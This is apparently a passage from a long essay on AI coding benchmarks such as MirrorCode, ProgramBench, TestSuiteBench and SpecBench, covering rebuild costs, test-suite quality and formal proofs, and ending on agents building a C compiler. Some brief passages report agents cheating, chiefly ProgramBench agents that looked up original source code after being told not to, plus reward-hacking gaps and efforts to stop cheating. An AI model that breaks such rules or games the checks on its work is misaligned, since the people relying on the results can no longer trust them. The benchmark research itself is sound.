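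Companies sometimes need such a copy, for instance when other systems depend on a program that the company can no longer maintain. But they usually have the source code, which makes their task easier than the ones in these benchmarks. For a coder writing something new, the benchmarks mostly measure how well an agent can implement requirements when every question about them already has an answer.

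### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed *MirrorCode* with METR, which is best known for measuring AI systems' time horizons. The benchmark's 25 programs include small Unix utilities, compression and cryptography tools, and interpreters, which run code written in a particular language.

The agent can run the original program with any input but can't read its contents. It also gets the documentation, a set of example tests, and a tool it can use any number of times to score its code against those tests. It has no internet access and can't use third-party libraries. The harness is simple, but it condenses the earlier part of a session when the text becomes too long for the model to process at once.

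Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which come from the original's test suite, real data and language models. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the new program passes every test.

Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, so the agent can't simply store the right answers. It scores submissions on a separate system where the original program isn't installed, so a wrapper that passes every request to the original would fail. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current version of the harness.

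MirrorCode's budget is unusually large. Many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. In the MirrorCode paper's experiments, each attempt could use a billion tokens, with a separate allowance for the largest programs and no time limit. A billion tokens is roughly the length of 7,500 long novels, although an agent rereads much of its text many times.

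### Gotree in 14 hours

The original gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing the dates attached to a tree. Gotree therefore still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably treats the result as a near-perfect copy. If the share of hidden tests for gotree was close to the average, the agent had never seen about 680 of the tests.

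Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task, but it hasn't measured this. In a podcast that Epoch AI recorded before the full release, Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, said that the human times for MirrorCode's tasks were guesses and that there was no data on them. For example, he guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild a program that converts Markdown, a simple format for writing web text. The original has about 16,000 lines of C, and he called his guess extremely speculative. He wasn't discussing gotree's range in particular, but that range looks like the same kind of guess, since its top is more than eight times its bottom.

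The agent costs much less than a programmer across the range of time estimates. At the median programmer's pay of $47.44 an hour, two 40-hour weeks cost about $3,800 and 17 weeks about $32,000, which is between 15 and 130 times what the agent cost. Even if a very good engineer could finish in one week, the work would cost about $1,900 at that rate, more than seven times the agent's cost.

As with Zero2Repo, these costs exclude the work of deciding how the program should behave and preparing the tests. The agent cost about 1.6 cents per line of the original program, but that rate may not hold for a program as large as an operating system.

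Gotree may also be easier than its length suggests. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the benchmark, objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture connecting them. An agent could then write one small piece at a time, with many similar examples in its training data. This seems plausible for gotree. If its code were spread evenly over 40 commands, each would have about 400 lines, and a mistake in one would rarely break another.

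The objection is weaker for interpreters, whose parts depend heavily on one another. A program made of many small pieces can also be hard to rebuild if each piece has awkward exceptions. AI did worst on ruff, which checks Python code against a long list of largely separate rules. Still, 16,000 lines of gotree probably contain less architectural work than 16,000 lines of a database, so the price of rebuilding one is a poor guide to the price of rebuilding the other.

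### What the models failed to rebuild

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56% at the June 2026 release, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Unsuccessful runs typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

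More than 56% of the programs were within reach. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the paper as reporting that 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run across all models and attempts. Four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model came first. An employer with a good set of acceptance tests could run several attempts and keep one that passes.

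That leaves four programs on which no run reached 99%. Besides ruff, models had particular trouble with giac_subset (a mathematics package) and mailauth (a library that checks whether an email comes from its stated sender).

Accounts differ on whether any model rebuilt the largest programs. The paper, as Clark quotes it, lists pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files, among the successful rebuilds. The original has about 61,000 lines. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Both could be right if pkl, like gotree, was a near miss that the paper calls a success.

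Line counts are an unreliable guide to difficulty here. Clark gives 87,000 lines for qsv_select, which only selects and reorders the columns of a table. That doesn't take so many lines, so the count presumably includes code from the larger toolkit around it.

One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, about as much as 55 hours of a programmer's time. Epoch AI cites this run to show how large a budget it allows, and doesn't present it as a success. Under the rules of its current leaderboard, the attempt would have ended after seven days. The leaderboard allows ten billion tokens per attempt, leaves out the small programs, and usually requires each program to be written in both Go and Ada, a much less common language. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the 56%.

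### ProgramBench: the same idea without visible tests

Yang, Lieret and their colleagues, most of them at Meta, published ProgramBench in May 2026. The agent again gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation and any files the agent could not reasonably make itself, such as test images. The agent has no internet access. It may use any programming language and must deliver the source code and a script that builds the program.

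The agent sees none of the tests. Another agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote them by running the original program on many inputs and recording the results. It could read the source code, and it kept adding tests to reach parts of the program that earlier tests had missed. The researchers then discarded any test that the original failed or that a dummy program could pass. This process produced almost 249,000 tests. A company with a reference implementation could generate tests in a similar way and avoid much of the manual work that Zero2Repo's tests required.

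| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Size of the originals | about 16,000 lines for gotree, 61,000 for pkl | median 8,635 lines, largest 2.7 million |
| Tests the agent can see | about two-thirds | none |
| Limit per attempt | a billion tokens, except for the largest programs | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Needed to solve a program | every test | every test |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

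None of the nine models in the first experiment solved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). Models did better on small command-line tools than on FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, or the interpreter for the web language PHP.

On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at its two highest reasoning settings, writing the program in C in one run and in Python in the other. At the highest setting, GPT-5.5 also did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on all of the benchmark's measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench*, an undated database entry, covers 12 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that it can still show improvement. Since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did so well on Zero2Repo, the score of zero at launch probably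 understates what agents could do by October.

### Why one model scored 56% and 0%

Both benchmarks require a program to pass every test, so strict scoring alone can't explain the difference. But it does mean that a few remaining errors are enough to fail a nearly correct program, as with Zero2Repo's YAML library.

Visible tests help the agent find those last errors. Suppose that Epoch AI hides a random 34% of a program's tests, and that the agent's version has a fault that affects three of them. The chance that all three are hidden is

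0.34³ ≈ 0.04

so in 96% of cases the agent will see at least one failure and can look for the cause. A fault that affects only one test has a 66% chance of showing up. In ProgramBench, the agent discovers a fault only if it thinks of the right input and compares the two programs itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement on NL2Repo-Bench when it could see the tests also suggests that this matters a great deal.

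The agent can also use the tests to decide whether to continue. If 60 tests still fail, it hasn't finished. Adamczewski gives this as one reason why agents can keep working on MirrorCode for so long, since a precise specification lets them judge their own progress. In ProgramBench, an agent can mistake a half-correct program for a finished one.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues argue that ProgramBench's budget limits didn't hold the models back, because agents submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. The limits did make little difference for most models, although Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks. But an agent that stopped early might have done better if it had continued.

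GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. It averaged 16 model calls and 33 cents per program, and wrote nearly all of its code in one step. In about 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. A programmer who wrote an entire database in one sitting, without revising it, would not expect it to work. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree.

Spending more doesn't automatically produce a better program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent $27.09 per program, seven times as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and got fewer of them above 95%. But comparing two different models doesn't show what either would gain from a larger budget. MirrorCode's evidence on this is suggestive at best. Before the release, Adamczewski said that the best systems could not finish the hardest programs within about a billion tokens, and guessed that they could with more. He gave pkl as an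 example of a program of that size. Claude Opus 4.7 later rebuilt pkl, at least nearly, but the model may have improved as well as the budget. A large budget probably helps most when the agent can find out what is still wrong.

Program size explains only part of the difference in results. ProgramBench's largest programs are much larger than MirrorCode's, and its six-hour limit is too short for a fair test of rebuilding FFmpeg. But its median program is only about half as long as gotree, and at launch the models failed to complete the small programs too.

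The documentation is probably more important for the large programs. A manual for a tool that reorders the columns of a table can describe nearly everything the tool does. FFmpeg's manual can list the video formats the program supports without explaining how each one stores a picture, and much of the work is in those details. Yang and Lieret's team checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. They also note that an agent could discover the result of any test by running the same command on the original program. The tests are therefore fair, but the answers are still hard to find, because the agent has to choose a few hundred useful commands from a practically unlimited number. MirrorCode's example tests narrow the choice by showing which kinds of input matter. A fuller written specification could do the same, and researchers have since written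 specifications for ProgramBench's programs.

MirrorCode is closer to a project where the coder can use a thorough acceptance test suite. ProgramBench is closer to one where the coder gets the tests only after delivering the code, and most coders work somewhere between the two.

### Did the models remember the code?

The original programs' code was probably in the models' training data, as with many of Zero2Repo's projects. If the models had memorised it, these results would be much weaker evidence that they can implement a specification. An agent that reproduces gotree from memory might be unable to build a company's private payroll program from an equally good specification.

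Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized the code. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them. It also expects the ability to rebuild programs to carry over to code that wasn't in the models' training data. This is reasonable, but a screen can miss knowledge that a model uses without repeating the original text. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private to prevent future models from training on those tasks, but if the programs are open source, their original code can still be in the training data.

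In another check, Yang, Lieret and colleagues required the agents to use a different language from the original's, so that they couldn't copy remembered code line by line. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the others hardly changed. If the models had relied mainly on exact recall, nearly all of them would probably have done worse. But the check isn't decisive, because a model can translate code that it remembers. The rule also raised Python's share of the programs from 36% to over half, and some models may simply be better at Python.

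A model's memory of a program's behaviour is harder to rule out than its memory of the code. Language models have been trained on many questions and answers about SQLite, a database found in most phones, so they would know much of what it should do even without having seen its source code. Human coders also have this advantage when they rebuild a familiar tool. Neither has it with a private program that only one company uses, so success rates on such programs could well be lower.

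Blocking internet access removed a more direct way to get the original code. When the ProgramBench team allowed internet access but told the agents not to cheat, a panel of nine language models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. In most of these cases, the agent had looked up the source code. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the model. But an employer who lets an agent search the web may want to check where the agent's code came from, especially if the original's licence restricts copying.

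### Programs that pass but differ inside

The rebuilt programs often look quite different from the originals. Among ProgramBench runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. Agents wrote fewer, longer functions. Some of the missing code probably belonged to features the agents had not rebuilt. Shorter code can be an improvement, but putting most of a large program into one file usually makes it harder for several people to work on.

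ProgramBench doesn't score any of this, and it doesn't measure speed or memory use. A rebuilt database that gave correct answers a thousand times more slowly than the original could still pass, though few customers would accept it.

The tests may also miss incorrect behaviour. Line coverage, a common measure of a test suite, is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. In a sample of 100 programs, ProgramBench's generated tests covered 79.7% of the lines on average, and the projects' own tests covered 56.8%. On 12 projects with a dedicated suite for the whole program's behaviour, the generated tests covered 62% of the lines and the developers' tests covered 66%. The generated tests covered 47% of FFmpeg and only 13% of Doxygen, a program that produces documentation from source code. An agent could therefore pass every Doxygen test with a program that lacks most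 of what the original can do.

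## Checking code against a specification: tests and proofs

In Zero2Repo, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the agent didn't have to write the tests used to decide whether its program was acceptable. A coder who implements a new specification has to write many such tests. In October 2026, agents were much worse at writing tests than at writing code, and even the best agent's tests missed nearly half the faults researchers had planted in working programs. A mathematical proof can rule out faults that tests miss, and agents have become good at short proofs. But a proof shows only that the code matches the specification, which may itself be wrong.

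### Measuring a test suite

A long test suite can still catch few bugs. To measure how well a suite catches them, testers put a different bug into each of several copies of a correct program and count how many copies fail at least one test. The altered copies are called mutants, and the share that fail is the suite's mutation score.

A tester could make ten broken versions of the parser that must pass decimals, and only decimals, to the caller's converter. One ignores the converter, another applies it to whole numbers too, a third gives it a rounded number instead of the original characters, and the other seven break other rules. If six of the ten fail at least one test, the mutation score is 60%. The four that pass every test show where tests are missing. For example, a test that reads 0.1 with an exact-decimal converter would expose the version that ignores the converter and the one that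 rounds first, but not the one that also converts whole numbers.

As in ProgramBench, tests that fail on the original program don't count, since a suite that rejected everything would otherwise score 100%.

### TestSuiteBench

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to assess whether agents can test a program from its specification alone. It includes 165 command-line programs from ProgramBench, with a median length of about 7,000 lines. In one task, the agent writes a complete test suite from the specification without seeing the program. In another, it writes the program from the same specification.

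The specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted each one from the program's existing tests, so that it would describe everything those tests check. To find gaps, the researchers had one agent build the program from the draft and another write tests from it. They ran the new program against the reference tests, and the new tests against the original program and its mutants. For each failure, an agent decided whether the draft was incomplete, ambiguous or wrong on the point, or whether it was clear and the agent using it had made a mistake. The researchers corrected the draft wherever it had caused the failure, and repeated the process until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests.

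A manual check also found twenty specifications that required an error message to name the exact line of the original source code where the program had crashed, which no coder could have known.

The programs have an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant breaks a single requirement. A typical program has hundreds of reference tests, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one of them.

| Model | Reference tests its own program passes | Faults its own tests catch | Cost per test suite |
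|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 37.7% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 28.6% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 19.3% | $0.03 |

The pass rates for programs are averages, and a program that passes 92% of its tests would still fail under Zero2Repo's all-or-nothing rule. But these rates show that the stronger models understood most of each specification. The tests that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote also show this, because about 95% of them were valid, meaning that the original program passed them. However, these tests left a great deal unchecked.

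A fault in ast-grep, a program that searches source code for patterns, shows how this happens. The specification lets a user name several files in one search. The mutant searches the first file and ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that searches two files and requires results from both, so the mutant fails it. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the same command with one file. The mutant and the original print the same output for one file, so no number of single-file tests would distinguish them.

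Egashira and colleagues found that this was common. The agents tested the main features but left out unusual cases and combinations of options, which are numerous: a program with 20 options has 190 pairs. In other cases an agent tried the right input but hardly checked the output. One mutant, asked for a script for a command shell called Elvish, produced a script for a different shell. Claude Opus 5 requested the Elvish script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the mutant passed.

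Unclear specifications don't explain the low scores. When the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to run, more of its tests were valid, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Small test suites explain only part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer and still missed 45% of the faults. Spending more helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 31.3% of the faults at its low reasoning setting and 46.5% at a very high one, for about five times the cost.

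It would be a mistake to read the 92% and the 50% as marks on the same scale. The researchers kept mutants that only one or a few reference tests detect, and many real faults are easier to find because they affect several things at once. Suppose that a suite properly checks 55% of a program's behaviours, and that a fault affects three unrelated ones. The chance that the suite misses it is

0.45³ ≈ 0.09

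so it would catch about 91% of such faults. On the other hand, an agent's own misreadings of the specification may be harder for it to catch than planted faults, since its tests can share them.

There is also no human score to compare with, because nobody has given a professional tester the same 5,600 words and counted the faults their tests caught. The reference suite catches every mutant only because the researchers removed the ones it missed. I would guess many programmers' first test suites would score well below 100%, and perhaps below 55%.

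### Do weak tests rule out autonomous development?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents will not be able to develop new software fully autonomously until they can write strong test suites from specifications. They reason that new software has no reference implementation or existing tests, so an agent must check its work with tests it writes itself, and those tests miss too much.

The assumption that the agent must supply the tests is weak. A client can write acceptance tests or pay a separate tester to do so, and many companies already work this way. In the earlier invented example, such tests made the agent far cheaper than the coder, but that comparison left out the cost of writing the tests, which can be large.

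Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes Centaur, a chip designer that had about 20 test engineers for 20 logic designers when Luu left in 2013 and shipped less than one significant visible bug a year. Luu estimates that testing took about 55% of the effort, so if AI systems had done all of the design work and none of the testing, more than half of the labour would have remained. Most software companies spend much less on testing and ship many more bugs.

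In TestSuiteBench, adding test suites written by other AI systems helped surprisingly little. Claude Opus 5's suites alone caught 54% of the mutants, and adding those by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. The models evidently miss many of the same mutants.

Luu had more success with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and looking for crashes or broken rules. One rule might be that a file must be unchanged after the program saves and reopens it. For most projects, a fuzzer written by a language model found real and often serious bugs within minutes. But as of June 2026 the models chose and combined inputs badly and needed a lot of direction. Luu also hadn't managed to build a process in which agents kept improving the tests without feedback from people or from users of the product. This is one engineer's experience, but it fits the ast-grep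 example, where the missing element was a second file.

The conclusion also depends on how reliable the software has to be. Companies often release software with known gaps in its tests, and a small internal tool may be good enough even if some unusual combinations of options fail. An agent could develop such a tool alone today. For a payroll system, Egashira and colleagues are probably right that the agent's own tests would not be enough. Agents could then take over writing the code well before they could take over checking it. Since a coder normally does both, that would replace only part of the job.

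### Features that work alone and fail together

Tests written by someone else can still mislead if they check each feature separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured by how much. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination, without adding any requirement that the specification lacks. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, and it would be zero for a program that met the specification.

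One task was to build a database. The visible tests checked separately whether it could join two tables, such as employees and departments, and group the rows of a table. A hidden test combined the two, for instance by counting the employees in each department. One agent's database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The database had separate code for joining and grouping, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

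Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests. With Claude Code, the average gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. But they found that deliberate cheating was rare. Much of the gap came from parts that worked alone but failed together, or from failures in unusual cases.

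The gap was larger for longer programs. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, while above 25,000 lines it reached 100. The researchers also looked at the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. As a formula,

increase in gap ≈ 27 × log₁₀(new length / old length)

so doubling the length adds about 8 points. This is a rough tendency at best. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some long programs consist of parts that barely interact. The line also can't continue forever, since a gap can't exceed 100 points.

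The main models in these experiments were GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are several generations behind those of October. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the gap is probably smaller now. It can also occur when a person supervises the agent. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under supervision passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which its original test suite had never included.

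An obvious remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. This cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests help an agent that could have built the right thing but didn't know it hadn't, and help much less if the agent can't make the parts work together.

### A proof for a five-line function

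A program with 20 on/off settings has about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations. Tests can cover only some of them. A proof can cover them all, but it needs a formal specification, written in mathematical language precise enough for a machine to check whether the code meets it.

This function, in the language Python, finds the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
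        if x > m: m = x
    return m
```

The function starts with the first number and compares it with each number in turn, keeping the larger one. Its formal specification has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees if the precondition holds. The precondition is that the list contains at least one number, because the second line would fail on an empty list. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

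To prove this, we show that throughout the loop, m comes from the list and no number checked so far is larger than m. This statement is true at the start, because m is the first number and the loop hasn't checked anything yet. Now suppose it's true before the loop looks at the next number, x. If x is larger than m, the function replaces m with x, which comes from the list and is larger than everything before it. If x isn't larger, m stays the same and the statement still holds. When the loop ends, it has checked the whole list, so the statement is now the same as the postcondition.

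In a machine-checked proof, a program called a verifier checks that each of these steps follows and rejects the proof if one doesn't. As long as the verifier, the compiler and the computer work correctly, the proof covers every list, whereas testing the function on [5, 3, 7] checks only that list.

### What agents could prove in 2025 and 2026

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested language models on vericoding, their term for writing both code and proof from a formal specification. The results are now out of date, but they show where the difficulty was. The tests used Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a language whose verifier works out many proof steps automatically. Verus does something similar for Rust, where the proof must also show that no calculation exceeds the largest number the machine can store. Lean, which mathematicians also use, generally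 requires the author to supply more of the proof.

| System | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

The widely quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, usually within five attempts per model. Most tasks involved a single function and needed fewer than 100 lines. Writing the code was easy for the models, and most of the difficulty was in the proofs.

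Agents have since improved, although the tests aren't the same. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), an agent verified 725 of 782 existing Dafny programs, or 92.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89% on the same collection in 2025, so short Dafny proofs were already close to solved.

Larger programs are a better test. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 43 small repositories to complete in Lean. The repositories have fixed interfaces and a total of 2,705 formal specifications, which people reviewed. The agent has 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. *Vero* didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably do better.

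As with Zero2Repo, a model can meet a high share of single requirements without finishing the program, but here the unfinished programs were less often close to complete. GPT-5.5 left 16 repositories unfinished, and nine of them had more than ten specifications still to prove. Those specifications often depended on the same insight, similar to the statement about m in the five-line function but much harder to find, so missing it could block a whole group of proofs.

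The tasks are also smaller than the word "repository" suggests. The original projects averaged about 2,900 lines, but the agent is given most of the definitions. GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof for each line of code. In five cases, agents made the proof easier by replacing a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. This was allowed because the specifications didn't mention speed, but the slower code might be a problem for a client with a large database.

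### The human cost of proof: seL4

seL4 is the best-known example of how much work people have to put into proofs. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The group proved 7,500 lines of the C correct, with a 200,000-line proof that people wrote and a machine checked.

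The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation where the group then worked, list two person-years for the design, 12 for the proof of the kernel, and ten for general tools and methods. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives 22 person-years for the verification, presumably by adding the proof to the tools and methods. The first version of the C code took two weeks, and debugging and testing took another two months. The part of the work closest to the coder's narrow job was therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

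NICTA estimated that the proof for a second project of this kind would take about six person-years, because the tools now existed. Building a similar kernel by ordinary methods would take four to six person-years in all. Proof would therefore roughly double the work, which may be acceptable for aircraft software but hardly for a website.

If agents could write such proofs, this calculation would change a great deal. At GPT-5.5's pace in Vero, about 1,000 lines of proof in 90 minutes, 200,000 lines would take around 12 days. That estimate is almost certainly too optimistic, because long proofs build on layers of intermediate results. In Vero, the other agents and settings proved 84% of the specifications that a GPT-5.5 proof established without intermediate results, but only 51% of those where the proof needed a chain of four or more. Large proofs are also slow to check. In one part of seL4,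 a single step takes more than a minute to process, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). An agent that tried 1,000 such steps one after another would wait about 17 hours.

### Why a proof can't show that the specification was right

Suppose a shop asks for the highest price in its list, and a coder uses the five-line function with its proof. The shop then finds that the result is the price of a product it stopped selling two years ago. The proof is still valid, because it shows that the code meets the postcondition, which requires the largest number in the list. The shop wanted the highest price among products still on sale, but no verifier could have detected the mismatch because that requirement isn't in the formal specification.

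A specification can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list but whose postcondition only requires a result of at least zero. A function that always returns 0 meets that condition, and the verifier accepts the proof, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

This also happens in practice. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from other languages. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its results, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would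 eventually stop. Their own system requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on a harder set still failed hidden tests. A wrong specification is the most likely cause, although errors in the tests or in the translation to Rust could account for some failures.

The danger is greater when the agent writes the formal specification too. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that verification then shows only that the program meets the specification the model wrote. A client who can't read mathematical notation would struggle to spot and challenge a mistake in that specification.

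Trying to prove that code meets its specification exposes some bad specifications, because the proof fails if the requirements contradict each other or demand the impossible. NICTA reported that testing had found 16 bugs in seL4, and that the proof work then found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Vero similarly lets an agent prove that no program could satisfy a requirement. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish that the specifications are correct or complete, since a requirement can be consistent and still not be what anyone wanted.

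The practical way to catch a weak postcondition is to give it some right answers and some wrong ones and see which it accepts. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition that requires only a result of at least zero accepts both 7 and 0, so it is too weak. Someone still has to know that 0 is wrong, and for the shop's price list that means asking the shop.

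## A C compiler written by a group of agents

People settled long ago what a C compiler should do in most cases, whereas only the shop could decide which price was right. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular type of processor, and C is the language of much basic software, including the Linux kernel. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and cost just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a version of Linux that started up, but it produced slow programs and relied on an existing compiler for some steps. By the end, new features kept breaking old ones.

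### Why a compiler suits agents

C has a public standard, and compiler developers have built large test suites for it over several decades. GCC, a free compiler that dates from 1987, can serve as the reference implementation, because a correct C program should normally behave the same way whichever compiler translated it. Existing software provides more tests. For example, if a database passes its own tests when compiled with GCC but fails them when compiled with a new compiler, the new compiler is probably at fault.

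Lattner (2026), who built a competing C compiler called Clang, gives another reason in *The Claude C Compiler*. Compilers have clearly separated layers and consistent names, so both people and language models can learn their structure by reading code.

Carlini's own specification was short. He asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with GCC, could compile Linux and supported several types of processor. He made a few design decisions and left the rest to the agents. They had no internet access, and he doesn't mention giving them the C standard, so they probably relied on the tests and on what Claude had learned in training. The standard alone would not have been enough to compile Linux, which uses features that GCC added to the language.

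### How the agents divided the work

Claude Code normally does part of a long task and then waits for a person. Carlini's harness restarted it in an endless loop, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, choose the next one and continue until the compiler was perfect. (One agent accidentally shut down its own loop.) Each agent had its own container and copy of the code. They exchanged changes through Git, which also combines edits that different people make to the same files. One round of the loop went as follows:

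1. The agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. The file's name described the task, such as reading "if" statements. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another.
2. The agent worked on the task in its own copy.
3. It fetched the other agents' changes, resolved any conflicts, added its own changes to the shared version and deleted the text file.
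4. The harness started a new session in a fresh container.

The project took nearly 2,000 of these sessions. No agent directed the others, and most picked the next obvious problem. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or criticising its design.

Claude wrote all of the code, and Carlini spent most of his effort on the environment the agents worked in. He found test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and watched for mistakes and added tests for them. Each session began with no memory of the project, so he told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress. He cut the test output to a few lines because a model can process only so much text at once. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could detect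 when it had broken something, and together the agents covered every test.

### Splitting up Linux with GCC

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different open-source program. The work of compiling Linux was harder to divide because Linux is a single program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

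Carlini solved this by mixing the two compilers. A kernel consists of thousands of files, which don't all have to be translated by the same compiler. His new test harness gave most of the files, chosen at random, to GCC and the rest to Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files that Claude's compiler mistranslated were among those given to GCC. If it failed, the harness could move some of the files from Claude's compiler to GCC and try again.

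Suppose the kernel has 2,844 files, Claude's compiler gets 284 of them, and it translates one of those wrongly. If half of the suspect files go back to GCC each time, 142 suspects remain after the first build, 71 after the second, and so on. The number of builds needed is about

log₂(284) ≈ 8.1

so nine builds are enough to find the file. Another agent starts with a different random group and will usually find a different fault, which lets the agents work in parallel again.

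Halving doesn't work when two files work separately but fail together, because putting them in different halves makes both halves look correct. To find such pairs, Carlini had to add a method that tests combinations of files more systematically.

All this depends on having a finished compiler to use in place of the parts that don't work yet, and a coder writing something new has no such program.

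### What worked and what didn't

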